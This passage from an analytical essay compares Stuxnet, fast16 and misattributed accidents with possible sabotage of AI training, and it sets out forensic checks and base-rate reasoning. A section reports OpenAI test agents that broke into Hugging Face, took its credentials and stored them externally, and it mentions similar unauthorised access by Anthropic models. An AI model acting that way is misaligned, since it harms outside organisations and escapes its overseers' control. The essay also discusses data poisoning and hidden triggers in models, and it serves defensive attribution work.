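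*IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) describes a "mysterious halt" to enrichment at Natanz in November 2010. On 23 November Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but that Iranian vigilance had prevented any harm. Six days later President Ahmadinejad acknowledged that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", but Iran still did not admit that Stuxnet had attacked Natanz.

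Salehi's date fits the start of the trouble in module A26, but investigators could have worked out the date afterwards, so it does not show that Iran had recognised the attack in 2009. Once Iranian engineers knew about Stuxnet, they began to suspect sabotage behind ordinary glitches as well.

### The dispute over Stuxnet's effect

Nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected, so Langner calls the outcome unclear and allows that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause. That uncertainty is in tension with Langner's estimate of a two-year delay.

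The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and colleagues work, came to believe that Stuxnet had destroyed the 1,000 centrifuges. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) quotes it as calling the effect "significant". But the Iran Times reported that the institute also concluded that the damage was relatively limited and that Stuxnet did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. The institute estimated that another 1,000 centrifuges had broken in routine operation, about as many as the attack had destroyed. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), the plant was by then getting about as much product from its uranium as it had in the summer of 2009.

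NPR gives a higher figure, a fifth of the centrifuges Iran was using. A thousand centrifuges would be about 12% of those installed in November 2009, or 17% of those probably spinning, so the estimates may differ partly because of which centrifuges are included in the total.

### fast16 and the same wrong answer everywhere

fast16 escaped notice for much longer. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk described it in April 2026 in SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), a report from the research team of the security company SentinelOne. Their first clue was a leak. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published stolen tools of the US National Security Agency (NSA). These included a list that told the agency's hackers what to do if they found someone else's malware on a computer. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

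Someone uploaded a sample of fast16 to VirusTotal later that year. When SentinelLABS published its report, the service's antivirus programs still barely detected it. Timestamps in the code date its main components to the summer of 2005. SentinelLABS therefore says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, apparently counting to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. But according to Zero Day, Stuxnet's operators were already registering internet domains for it in November 2005, so the two may have belonged to the same campaign.

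fast16 altered programs that engineers and physicists use for precise calculations, such as simulating car crashes or the stresses in a building. It changed parts of a program as the computer loaded it, so that the program ran as usual but introduced small, systematic errors into its results. The malware did not install itself automatically on computers where it detected certain security products.

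An engineer who doubts a result can run the calculation again on another computer. fast16 copied itself across the local network so that the second computer would give the same wrong answer. Guerrero-Saade told NPR that the scientists would have kept getting wrong answers from the right formula wherever they went. He thought managers would almost certainly have doubted the scientists before they doubted the computers. His guess is plausible, but none of the victims has described what happened.

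### How firm the evidence on fast16 is

Researchers know more about what fast16 did than about whom it was meant to target. SentinelLABS compared its patterns with old software and found three likely targets: the American engineering program LS-DYNA, the Chinese engineering program PKPM and the water-modelling system MOHID. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis from the same month, also favoured LS-DYNA but had no solid evidence for it and could not identify the physical process.

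In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added a similar program, AUTODYN. Symantec found that fast16 targeted only simulations of high explosives. Its main changes took effect only if the simulated material became as dense as uranium does when compressed in a nuclear weapon. That condition would be useless for sabotaging ordinary engineering, so it is strong evidence that fast16 was aimed at nuclear weapons research.

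The evidence that the research was Iranian is good but circumstantial. Scientists in Iran used both programs at the time, and David Albright, the physicist who heads the institute, told Zero Day that the timing and the focus on uranium pointed to Iran, though he could not exclude North Korea or Syria. The dates are also a problem, because US intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, two years before the date of the known sample. However, Israeli and German agencies thought that Iran had revived it in 2005, and Albright believes that computer simulations continued on a reduced scale.

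In his blog post *Fast16 Malware* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier judges that fast16 was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States. The NSA's list shows that the agency knew about fast16 and suggests that it did not want its hackers to interfere, but an ally could have written the code. The NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency told NPR they had nothing to offer on the question, and the Israeli military did not reply. In its response, *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy treats the disclosure itself as a hostile act.

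The effect of fast16 is the least certain part, and no victim has come forward. Albright thinks the false results made engineers believe a sound design had failed, so they wasted time and money trying to correct it. He thinks a change of 1–5% would not have looked unusual. But the tampering grew as the simulated compression increased, and fast16 changed some outputs without changing others that depend on them. Symantec's researchers think an expert might have noticed the inconsistency. They leave open whether users saw a false failure, a false success or just strange numbers.

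The users may have noticed that something was wrong. fast16 worked with up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec's researchers suspect that users had returned to the older version because their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then added support for it. If so, the users were right to blame the software but mistook the attack for a bug.

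### What carries over to AI training

SentinelLABS calls fast16 a "harbinger" of sabotage against very expensive computing, and gives physics, cryptography and nuclear research as examples. Neither fast16 nor Stuxnet involved AI training, so any lessons for AI training have to come from how the attacks worked.

Ordinary failures are at least as common in training as they were at Natanz. At a failure rate of 10% a year, the plant would have lost about 2.4 centrifuges a day. Meta's Llama 3 run had 7.8 unexpected interruptions a day, or about 17 a year for every 100 chips. An interruption rarely destroys a chip, but ByteDance's software responds much as the protection system at Natanz did, by removing the suspect machine and letting work continue before anyone knows the cause.

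Training engineers also have to trust error measurements and logs that usually come from the computers that train the model. An attacker who controls those computers might falsify this data, as Stuxnet did with the pressure readings.

fast16 points to a further weakness. ByteDance's group tests find a bad machine because the groups without it behave normally. If an attacker altered software that every machine uses, all the groups could return the same wrong result and no machine would stand out. The summation bug in GPT-4.5 was an accidental version of this problem, but it crashed the run, so OpenAI's engineers had something to investigate. A change that caused only small errors might have given them nothing.

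### What does not carry over

Unlike a bomb designer without nuclear tests, AI developers can check their results by evaluating a model throughout its training, using separate computers with different chips and software. They would probably notice within days if sabotage had badly damaged the model's abilities. They could still miss a slight loss of quality, as Anthropic's regular tests did in 2025, and they could not determine the cause from a poor score alone.

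Another advantage is that AI engineers can load an old checkpoint and repeat the same training steps on other machines. Iran could replace a broken centrifuge but could not rerun the weeks in which it had failed. If the two training results differ by more than normal rounding would explain, something was wrong with one set of machines or its software. The method fails if both sets contain the same altered code, or if the corruption began before the oldest checkpoint the engineers kept.

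Leading AI companies also have many more engineers to work on a problem, and they can ask chip makers and other users of the same software for help. Iran had fewer people to ask. Siemens, which made the plant's controllers, had stopped selling them to Iran, and Iran never let inspectors examine its control equipment closely.

A saboteur of AI training would also have to deal with a target that keeps changing. Langner notes that small changes to the layout of the cascades would have made the earlier version of Stuxnet useless, and Iran did make such changes. fast16's developers had to keep up with new versions of the simulation software over several years. Training code changes much faster, and ByteDance's engineers often stopped jobs to alter it. An attacker would need continuing access, or a way into some component that rarely changes. But each change the engineers make also adds another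 possible innocent explanation when something goes wrong.

An attacker targeting a training run would also have less time than Stuxnet's operators, who had about three years before anyone discovered the worm. A training run lasts weeks or months, so an attacker trying to ruin a single run would have to do damage faster, which would make the damage easier to notice. An attacker who wanted to slow a rival's whole programme could spread the damage over many runs.

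Investigators now have AI to help them. Guerrero-Saade found the fast16 sample in 2019 but could not work out what it did. According to NPR, Kamluk solved it in about two weeks and had AI models check the work, while Zero Day gives AI a larger part in the discovery. SentinelLABS later turned the investigation into an eight-stage test. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of six families of AI models completed it, though both made real errors. The test used malware that researchers had already found, whereas engineers with a failed training run would first have to suspect that malware was involved.

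## Accidents that were blamed on foreign attackers

In November 2011, a year after Iran acknowledged that software had damaged its centrifuges, a water pump burned out near Springfield, Illinois. American intelligence analysts blamed a hacker in Russia, and some journalists called the incident America's own Stuxnet. Within two weeks, federal investigators found that nobody had attacked the pump. Other failures blamed on foreign enemies took decades to explain, and a few are still disputed.

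### The Illinois water pump

The pump belonged to the Curran-Gardner water district. On 8 November the district called in a computer repairman, who checked the control system's logs and found that someone had logged in from a Russian internet address in June. As a precaution, the district told the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees rural water systems. The information then reached a state intelligence centre where Illinois police work with federal agencies. On 10 November the centre reported that an intruder from Russia had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out.

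Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, traced the login to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. Mimlitz was on holiday in Russia when the district phoned and asked him to check some data. He logged in with his own password and changed nothing. His username appeared in the log next to the Russian address, but the analysts assumed a hacker had stolen his password, and nobody called him. He told the Associated Press (2011) that he could have cleared the matter up quickly.

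The analysts also reinterpreted old faults to fit the theory. Their report linked the supposed intrusion to glitches in remote access that operators had noticed for two or three months before the pump failed. Mimlitz blamed the glitches on an ageing computer and on network changes that another contractor had made about a year earlier.

ICS-CERT, the federal team that handles attacks on industrial equipment, learned of the report only on 16 November (ICS-CERT, 2011). It found no evidence of an intrusion in the log file it obtained. Investigators then interviewed Mimlitz and reviewed the full logs, which showed an electrical or mechanical failure and no sign that anyone had turned the control system on and off. By then the report had leaked and the story had spread around the world, although the government had taken no action against Russia. The Illinois police and the Department of Homeland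 Security blamed each other for the report. According to Zetter, the centre's internal review examined how the report had leaked and left the error itself to the federal agencies.

A similar mistake followed in Vermont in December 2016. Burlington Electric, a small power company, told federal authorities about suspicious internet traffic from one laptop. A manager at the company told Fortune (2017) that someone in the government misread this as a Russian intrusion into the power grid and leaked it to *The Washington Post*, which published the story before checking with the company. The people who described the traffic as an attack had never examined the laptop. The authorities had already seen the same traffic at other companies, some outside the power industry. Within days, investigators found a common malicious program on the laptop, which Fortune described as probably unrelated to the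 Russian campaign.

### The USS *Maine*

On 15 February 1898, ammunition magazines near the bow of the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour and killed more than 260 of the crew. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans wanted to intervene. Theodore Roosevelt, the assistant secretary of the navy, privately blamed Spanish treachery the next day.

A US Navy court of inquiry interviewed survivors and sent divers to the wreck. On 21 March it concluded that a mine under the hull had set off the magazines, chiefly because the explosion had bent part of the keel and the bottom plates upwards. The court could not determine who had laid the mine. Spanish investigators decided that the explosion had started inside the ship. They pointed out that witnesses had seen no column of water and that nobody had found dead fish in the harbour, as they would have expected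 after a mine. Spain had offered a joint investigation, but the United States refused. The two countries were at war before the end of April. The Cuban revolt had already brought them close to war, so a finding of accident might not have kept the peace.

In 1911 the US Navy built a dam around the wreck of the Maine and pumped out the water so that a second board could examine the hull. The second board also blamed a mine, but placed the explosion further back and thought the charge was smaller. The verdict changed only in 1976, when Admiral Hyman Rickover published a new study. Two engineers working with Rickover reviewed the photographs and drawings from 1911 and found that an explosion inside the ship could account for the bent plates. Rickover thought the most likely cause was a fire in a coal bunker next to a magazine, since bunker fires had broken out on other American warships.

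Rickover's explanation is plausible and widely accepted, but nobody has proved it. A computer study commissioned by *National Geographic* for the centenary in 1998 found that a bunker fire could have heated the magazine enough to set it off. It also judged a mine more likely than Rickover had, though some engineers at the firm that ran the study disagreed with that judgement. After a century of study, experts with good access to the wreckage still disagree about how to interpret the bent metal.

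### The Shakhty trial

In March 1928 the Soviet government announced that mine engineers had spent years wrecking the coal mines around Shakhty, in the Donets Basin. Prosecutors charged 53 engineers and managers, three of them German, with flooding mine workings, ruining machinery and buying unsuitable equipment. They alleged that former mine owners living abroad and foreign intelligence services had directed the conspiracy.

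The mines did have frequent accidents, broken machinery and wasted investment, but they also had worn-out equipment, inexperienced workers and orders to produce more coal. The prosecution made little attempt to separate sabotage from the results of these conditions. It relied mainly on confessions that the secret police had extracted, and some defendants withdrew theirs in court. In July the judges sentenced eleven people to death, and the state executed five of them. Two of the Germans went free and the third received a suspended sentence. Germany had broken off trade talks with the Soviet Union over the arrests.

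The court never corrected its verdict. Russian prosecutors cleared the convicted engineers in 2000, 72 years after the trial. The Soviet police had a political use for a conspiracy and drew on a decade of mining failures to allege one, whereas the American naval officers in 1898 were trying to explain a puzzling event. Stalin later claimed that similar wreckers were hiding in every branch of industry. Any engineer who reported a breakdown now risked a charge of wrecking, so engineers had a strong reason to conceal faults.

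In 1933 Soviet prosecutors accused employees of another foreign company, charging six British engineers from Metropolitan-Vickers, an electrical equipment supplier, with espionage and with causing failures at power stations. Britain responded by banning most Soviet imports, and lifted the ban in July when the Soviet government released the two engineers it had imprisoned.

### Broken cables in the Baltic Sea

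Between October 2023 and January 2025, merchant ships dragging their anchors damaged a gas pipeline and a series of cables on the Baltic seabed. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, and saboteurs had blown up the Nord Stream gas pipelines there that September, so European governments readily suspected sabotage. Investigators identified the ship each time but had much more trouble establishing intent, because an anchor leaves the same furrow whether it slips by accident or the crew drops it on purpose.

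| Date | Damage | Ship | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, and data cables | *Newnew Polar Bear*, Hong Kong flag | China blamed a storm; Hong Kong later charged the captain with criminal damage |
| November 2024 | Data cables from Sweden to Lithuania and from Finland to Germany | *Yi Peng 3*, Chinese flag | Swedish accident investigators could not determine intent |
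| December 2024 | Power cable between Finland and Estonia, and four data cables | *Eagle S*, Cook Islands flag | A Helsinki court dismissed the charges because it lacked jurisdiction |
| January 2025 | Data cable between Sweden and Latvia | *Vezhen*, Maltese flag | A Swedish prosecutor ruled out sabotage |

The *Vezhen* case ended quickly because Sweden seized the ship and could examine it. Prosecutors first investigated the break as aggravated sabotage, but eight days after it happened they announced that bad weather, defective equipment and poor seamanship had damaged the cable.

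Investigators had much less access to the *Yi Peng 3*. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said within two days that nobody believed the damage was accidental. The ship then lay at anchor in international waters for a month while governments negotiated, and China let European officials aboard only to accompany its own inspection. In April 2025 the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority said the crew might have either released the anchor deliberately or failed to secure it properly, but it did not have enough evidence to determine which.

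Finnish police boarded the *Eagle S* within about a day, and prosecutors later charged the captain and two officers. The ship had dragged its anchor for some 90 kilometres, and the prosecution argued that the crew must have noticed. The defendants said that the anchor had fallen because of a technical fault. In October 2025 the court ruled that the case belonged to the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries, because the damage had occurred outside Finnish territorial waters. It did not find that the damage was accidental, and the prosecutors said they would appeal.

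Officials were also divided. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that American and European intelligence services were coming to believe that inexperienced crews on badly maintained ships had caused the recent cable breaks by accident. Some Finnish and other European politicians rejected this, arguing that a competent saboteur would make the damage look accidental. That month, while the cause was still disputed, NATO began sending extra ships, aircraft and drones to watch over the cables. These patrols could help against careless crews as well as hostile ones.

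### What Iran blamed on sabotage after Stuxnet

Iran had better grounds for suspicion than most countries, because it knew that foreign states had attacked its nuclear programme. In September 2012 the head of its atomic energy organisation, Fereydoun Abbasi, told an IAEA meeting that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant a month earlier. He suggested that saboteurs had infiltrated the IAEA, because its inspectors had asked to make a surprise visit the morning after the explosion. Days later an Iranian lawmaker said that security experts had found explosives inside equipment from the German company Siemens, which denied supplying the nuclear programme. Neither claim was absurd after Stuxnet, but Iran published no evidence that outsiders could check.

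The evidence is much stronger for two later incidents at Natanz. On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Officials first described it as an incident in an industrial shed under construction. The next day Iran's security council said it knew the cause but would not reveal it yet, and on 23 August the atomic energy organisation called the explosion sabotage. On 11 April 2021 the power supply to the underground centrifuge halls failed. A spokesman first called this an incident in the electricity network, but within hours Ali Akbar Salehi, who was again running the organisation, called it nuclear terrorism.

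Iran blamed Israel, and within a week of the power failure it had begun enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level until then and much closer to weapons grade. In a television interview that June, Yossi Cohen, who had just stepped down as head of the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad, came close to acknowledging that Israel was responsible for attacks at Natanz. Israel has not formally claimed responsibility for either incident, but Cohen's remarks and the choice of targets make accidents very unlikely.

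Other incidents are harder to classify. In the week before the 2020 explosion at Natanz, there was a blast near the Parchin military complex, east of Tehran, and another at a clinic in the city that killed 19 people. Officials blamed gas for both. Commentators abroad soon grouped these and other fires into a single sabotage campaign, though nobody produced good evidence that the clinic was a target. One proven attack makes the next gas explosion look suspicious, even though accidental explosions still happen.

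After Iran's twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, another series of fires and explosions hit the country. Officials publicly blamed gas leaks and old infrastructure, but three of them told *The New York Times* anonymously that they believed many of the incidents were sabotage. They may have been wrong, since a recent war would make anyone more suspicious, but their remarks suggest that a government's public explanation is a poor guide to what its officials think.

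### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face did not know whose AI agent had broken into its systems when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company said it had reported the incident to law enforcement, and it named no suspect. It considered two explanations for the model behind the agent. The attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, or might have used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. The models actually belonged to a developer that was testing them, a possibility the company had not listed.

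Two weeks later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained the company's assumptions in an interview. He said that when people think of cyberattacks, they think of nation states and hacker groups, not a prominent American company like OpenAI (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He was describing a general expectation and named no country. The report to the FBI does not show that Hugging Face suspected a foreign government either, because Delangue described reporting such incidents as mandatory.

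The cause emerged when the two companies compared what they had found. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity during a test of its models' hacking abilities, and its staff had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored with an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the account that the models had used with the outside service.

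On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's statement, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion while looking for the answers to the test. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) incorrectly dates the revelation to a conference talk weeks later. Accounts differ more seriously on what OpenAI knew earlier. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that OpenAI recognised its own agent as soon as it read Hugging Face's statement. OpenAI said that Reuters had made several errors but did not specify them. In both versions, Hugging Face had gone to the authorities before OpenAI told it the cause.

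The server name alone might not have identified the source of the attack. Hugging Face could have taken OpenAI for another victim, or wondered whether the attacker had planted the name. The matching credentials were better evidence, but the companies found the match only because OpenAI volunteered incriminating information. A Chinese lab that found the same evidence about its own models might have hesitated to call an American company, especially if American officials were already talking about a foreign attack.

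Such intrusions are also hard to classify as either accident or sabotage, because the models broke in on purpose, in that they were looking for something, but no person had ordered it. The closest older case is the Morris worm of 1988, which the Foundation for American Innovation compares with the Hugging Face intrusion. A graduate student at Cornell released a program to measure the size of the early internet, and a mistake in the code made it spread out of control and overwhelm about 6,000 computers. That night a scientist at Berkeley warned colleagues that they were under attack.

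The intrusion at Hugging Face was one of several such incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the policy institute IST, reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment.

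### Who gains from each diagnosis

The people who have to explain a failure often have a stake in the answer. If a mine sank the *Maine*, its officers were not to blame, and the naval court explicitly cleared them. An accidental fire would have raised questions about why the navy stored coal next to ammunition. At Shakhty, alleging a conspiracy let the Soviet government present the failures of its planning as evidence of its enemies' strength.

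An AI company could face a similar temptation if it spent a billion dollars on a training run and the model performed poorly. Blaming foreign sabotage would look much better to investors than blaming a bug in its own code, and it might bring the company government money or protection. Security agencies and firms that sell security products would also benefit from a confirmed attack.

Other people would prefer the cause to be an accidental fault. A confirmed attack means the security staff failed to stop it, and it may frighten customers. A government that announces an attack will face demands to retaliate, or to explain why it has not. That may be why Iranian officials blamed gas leaks in 2025 while privately suspecting Israel. A state that carried out the sabotage has an even stronger interest in having it judged an accident, so the attacker and an embarrassed victim can end up supporting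 the same false story.

An insurance payout can depend on how the insurer classifies the damage. After the NotPetya malware crippled Merck's computers in 2017, the drug company claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded warlike acts, and the United States and Britain had blamed the Russian military. Courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck in 2022 and 2023. A data centre operator with a stricter policy might lose its payout by proving that a foreign state caused its losses.

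The same interests were involved after the Hugging Face intrusion, although both companies agreed on the basic facts. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that if an engineer had set up the test environment wrongly, OpenAI would owe an apology but not the $100 million. The outlet describes Delangue as arguing for the interpretation that would cost OpenAI more. On television, however, Delangue compared the incident to a leaking dishwasher and said that engineers had made mistakes, which is close to the interpretation that would cost OpenAI less.

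Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) that OpenAI might have faced less pressure to explain itself if the damage had stayed inside its own systems. Companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others, while they can keep internal ones hidden. A ruined training run is an internal incident, and the company would usually control the logs, the investigation and the decision to tell anyone, so outsiders would have little chance to challenge its diagnosis.

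A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. Iran had political reasons to blame Israel for the damage at Natanz, and it was almost certainly right. An admission that harms the speaker deserves more trust. OpenAI's disclosure led a congressional subcommittee to request a briefing and state attorneys general to order OpenAI to preserve its records, so the company had little reason to claim responsibility falsely.

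Self-interest does not explain every false alarm. The analysts in Illinois had no obvious reason to want a Russian attack on a rural water pump. They wrote their report in two days without phoning the man whose name was in the log.

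## How to tell a fault from sabotage, and how base rates decide the answer

Engineers can often find the part that failed in a training run, but they have more trouble finding out whether somebody made it fail. Kokolis and colleagues sort the causes of failure on Meta's clusters into users' programs, system software and hardware, and recommend ruling out the unlikely ones until only a few remain. Engineers can't isolate sabotage this way, because it can occur in any of the three categories. An attacker can plant a bug in a program, alter the system software or damage a chip, and in each case engineers could correctly identify the faulty part and still miss the attack.

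An investigation needs security checks as well as debugging. It also needs an estimate of how common sabotage is, because a finding that would be convincing if attacks were common may mean very little if they are rare.

### Saving the evidence

Investigators have to copy the evidence before anyone restarts the run. They need the logs, the last good checkpoint, the exact version of the code, the batch of data the model was processing, and the random seeds (the starting numbers software uses to generate its random choices). Restarting a machine can erase its memory, and some malware exists only in memory.

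A team can preserve the evidence without keeping the run stopped. Wan and colleagues report that after one hang at ByteDance, training continued on spare machines while engineers spent several days testing the six machines that the software had removed.

In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI models from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) suggest that developers might store the weights, corrections, settings, seeds and data for every training step, but they expect this to create major storage problems. For a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy of the weights takes 800 gigabytes, so saving them at each of 100,000 steps would take 80 million gigabytes. Developers could use less storage by saving full checkpoints less often and recording a hash of every step. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, and changing even one bit of the file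 almost certainly changes the hash.

Old checkpoints can help date the start of a problem. Logs are less reliable, because an intruder who controls a machine may be able to edit them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping logs in storage where no one can change an entry after it is written, but a compromised machine can still write false entries there.

### Running the failed step again

Engineers can load a checkpoint from before the failure and repeat the step with the same data on different machines. If the failure disappears, they will suspect the original machines or a temporary fault. If it returns, they will suspect the code, the data or the saved weights. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes software that automates part of this by recomputing the latest step when it detects a suspicious update to the model.

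Neither result shows whether the cause was deliberate. A planted bug can crash every machine that runs it, just as an accidental one can. A failure that disappears on new machines could have come from a worn-out chip or malware on the old machines.

A rerun is most useful if healthy machines always produce exactly the same numbers, because any difference then means something is wrong. Ordinary training does not work this way, because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can vary between runs. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

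A GPU adds numbers on many small processors at once, often in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's account of its model, gives this as the typical reason training runs do not repeat exactly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) add in *OPEN-1B* that different kinds of chip use different instructions for the same operation and draw different random numbers from the same seed. Changing the number of machines can also change the order in which the model receives its data.

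Rounding differences start in the last digits and carry over into every later step. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), repeated runs of one small model with the same seed ended up to about 0.02 nats apart. A nat is a unit of training error, and a gap of 0.02 means that one model gives the correct next piece of text about 2% less probability on average. If sabotage changed the final error by less than this, investigators could not distinguish it from rounding by comparing final errors alone.

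Developers can make training runs repeatable by forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V4 to help debug hardware and software and trace sudden jumps in training error, and it reports little loss of speed. ByteDance also uses exact repeats. Wan and colleagues say that after changing the code, engineers sometimes go back several steps, rerun them, and check that the training error matches its earlier values bit for bit. Exact repeats are therefore practical in large-scale training, at least on the same kind of hardware.

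Getting identical results on different kinds of hardware slows training much more. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs in six servers, so that anyone could replay any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Training was about five times slower than with standard software. On a single server it was nearly seven times slower. The gap was smaller on six servers partly because a slow network slowed the standard software. The slowdown may shrink with further work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method for getting identical answers from a finished model reduced its throughput by 61.5%, and that other engineers later cut the overhead to about 34%.

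An exact replay on clean machines can prove that the cluster ran the declared code on the declared data. It would expose an intruder who had altered the calculation on the cluster. But if the declared data include poisoned documents, or the declared code contains a planted bug, the replay will reproduce the damage.

### Testing the chips

A faulty chip may make no errors when tested. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied fifteen machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for silent data corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that made all healthy machines produce identical results. In their first experiment, three of the fifteen faulty machines made no errors.

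Checking a machine closely can also make its faults rarer. One machine made very few errors when the researchers compared its results after every part of the calculation, but made errors at every step when they compared less often. They think the frequent comparisons reduced errors by lowering the load on the chips. Investigators who find no defect therefore cannot conclude that the hardware was sound and that someone must have interfered.

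ByteDance tests for this by giving every machine the same small model, weights and input. Each machine runs one training step, and the software compares the outputs bit for bit. Ma and colleagues suggest checking during the run, with a spare group of chips that repeats the work of a different group at each step. They also tried a checksum method that needs less computation, but it did not detect errors reliably.

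Finding a defective chip makes it more likely that the failure was an accident, but it doesn't rule out sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out MAIM in full, lists tampering with chip factories as a form of covert sabotage. A chip that someone deliberately weakened in the factory could fail in the same way as one with an ordinary defect. If many of the bad chips came from one shipment, investigators would have a reason to examine the supplier, but a poorly made batch would produce the same pattern.

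### Comparing code, data and weights with trusted copies

Engineers can find out whether the code on the cluster has changed by comparing its hash with that of a copy they trust. The same check works for stored data and saved checkpoints, so it can expose an attacker who replaces a checkpoint with a poisoned one. It does not work on the weights during training, because they change at every step and, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

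An intruder with access to a machine's memory could also change a model after software verifies it but before the chips use it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this attack and proposes running the checks on the GPUs, fast enough to repeat them often.

A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a hurried repair that left one machine with an old version of the code. ByteDance keeps a database of the changes its engineers make during a run, which would help investigators separate authorised changes from unexplained ones.

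Software can match its public version and still contain sabotage. The summation bug that crashed GPT-4.5's training was in PyTorch itself, so comparing the lab's copy with the public one would have found nothing wrong. If a foreign agent had slipped the same error into PyTorch, the copies would also have matched, and the same correction would have stopped the crashes. Investigators would have to study the history of the faulty lines to learn who wrote them, whether someone had stolen that person's account, and whether the error was a plausible slip in the work the author was doing.

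A dataset that matches its recorded hash may still have been poisoned before the developers recorded it. Filters are unlikely to remove every poisoned document. Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 malicious documents can plant a hidden trigger in a model. If a filter catches 99.9% of such documents, an attacker has to insert 250,000 for 250 to get through. For a very large model, those 250,000 documents would still be about 0.0003% of the training text.

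Investigators can search the finished model for hidden triggers, but they may not find them. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on this problem starting in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say that statistical analysis of a model's weights worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but needed far more computation, and they consider the problem unsolved for today's large language models.

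The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Finding a trigger therefore does not prove that somebody put it there.

### Looking for an intruder

To show that somebody acted deliberately, investigators need evidence about people as well as machines. They can look for unusual logins, unknown programs, unexplained changes to permissions, and connections to unfamiliar computers outside the company.

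An intrusion alone does not prove sabotage, because the intruder may have come only to steal. The analysts in Illinois connected a login from Russia with a pump that burned out five months later, but the two were unrelated. Investigators would have to show that the intruder reached the affected system before the failure and changed something that could have caused it. The best test is to make the same change on clean machines and see whether they fail in the same way, then undo it and see whether the failure stops. If both happen, the case for sabotage is strong even if sabotage is very rare, though the test does not show who sent the intruder.

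Finding no intruder is weaker evidence against sabotage, because employees who sabotage a run can use their own passwords and may know which systems nobody monitors. An attacker who plants poisoned documents on the public internet does not need to enter the company's network.

### Combining the evidence with the base rate

Most of these findings could occur with or without an attack, so investigators have to ask how much more often they would see each one after sabotage than after an ordinary fault. That number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines it with the base rate, the share of all failures that are sabotage:

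odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before the evidence × P(evidence if sabotage) / P(evidence if fault)

Odds of 1 to 4 mean one case of sabotage for every four faults, or a probability of 20%.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a test flags 99% of sabotage and also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary faults. Its likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. If one failure in 10,000 is sabotage, a million failures include 100 attacks and 999,900 faults. The test flags 99 of the attacks and 9,999 of the faults, so only about 1% of the 10,098 flagged failures are sabotage.

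| Assumed share of failures that are sabotage | Odds before the test | Odds after a flag | Probability that a flagged failure is sabotage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
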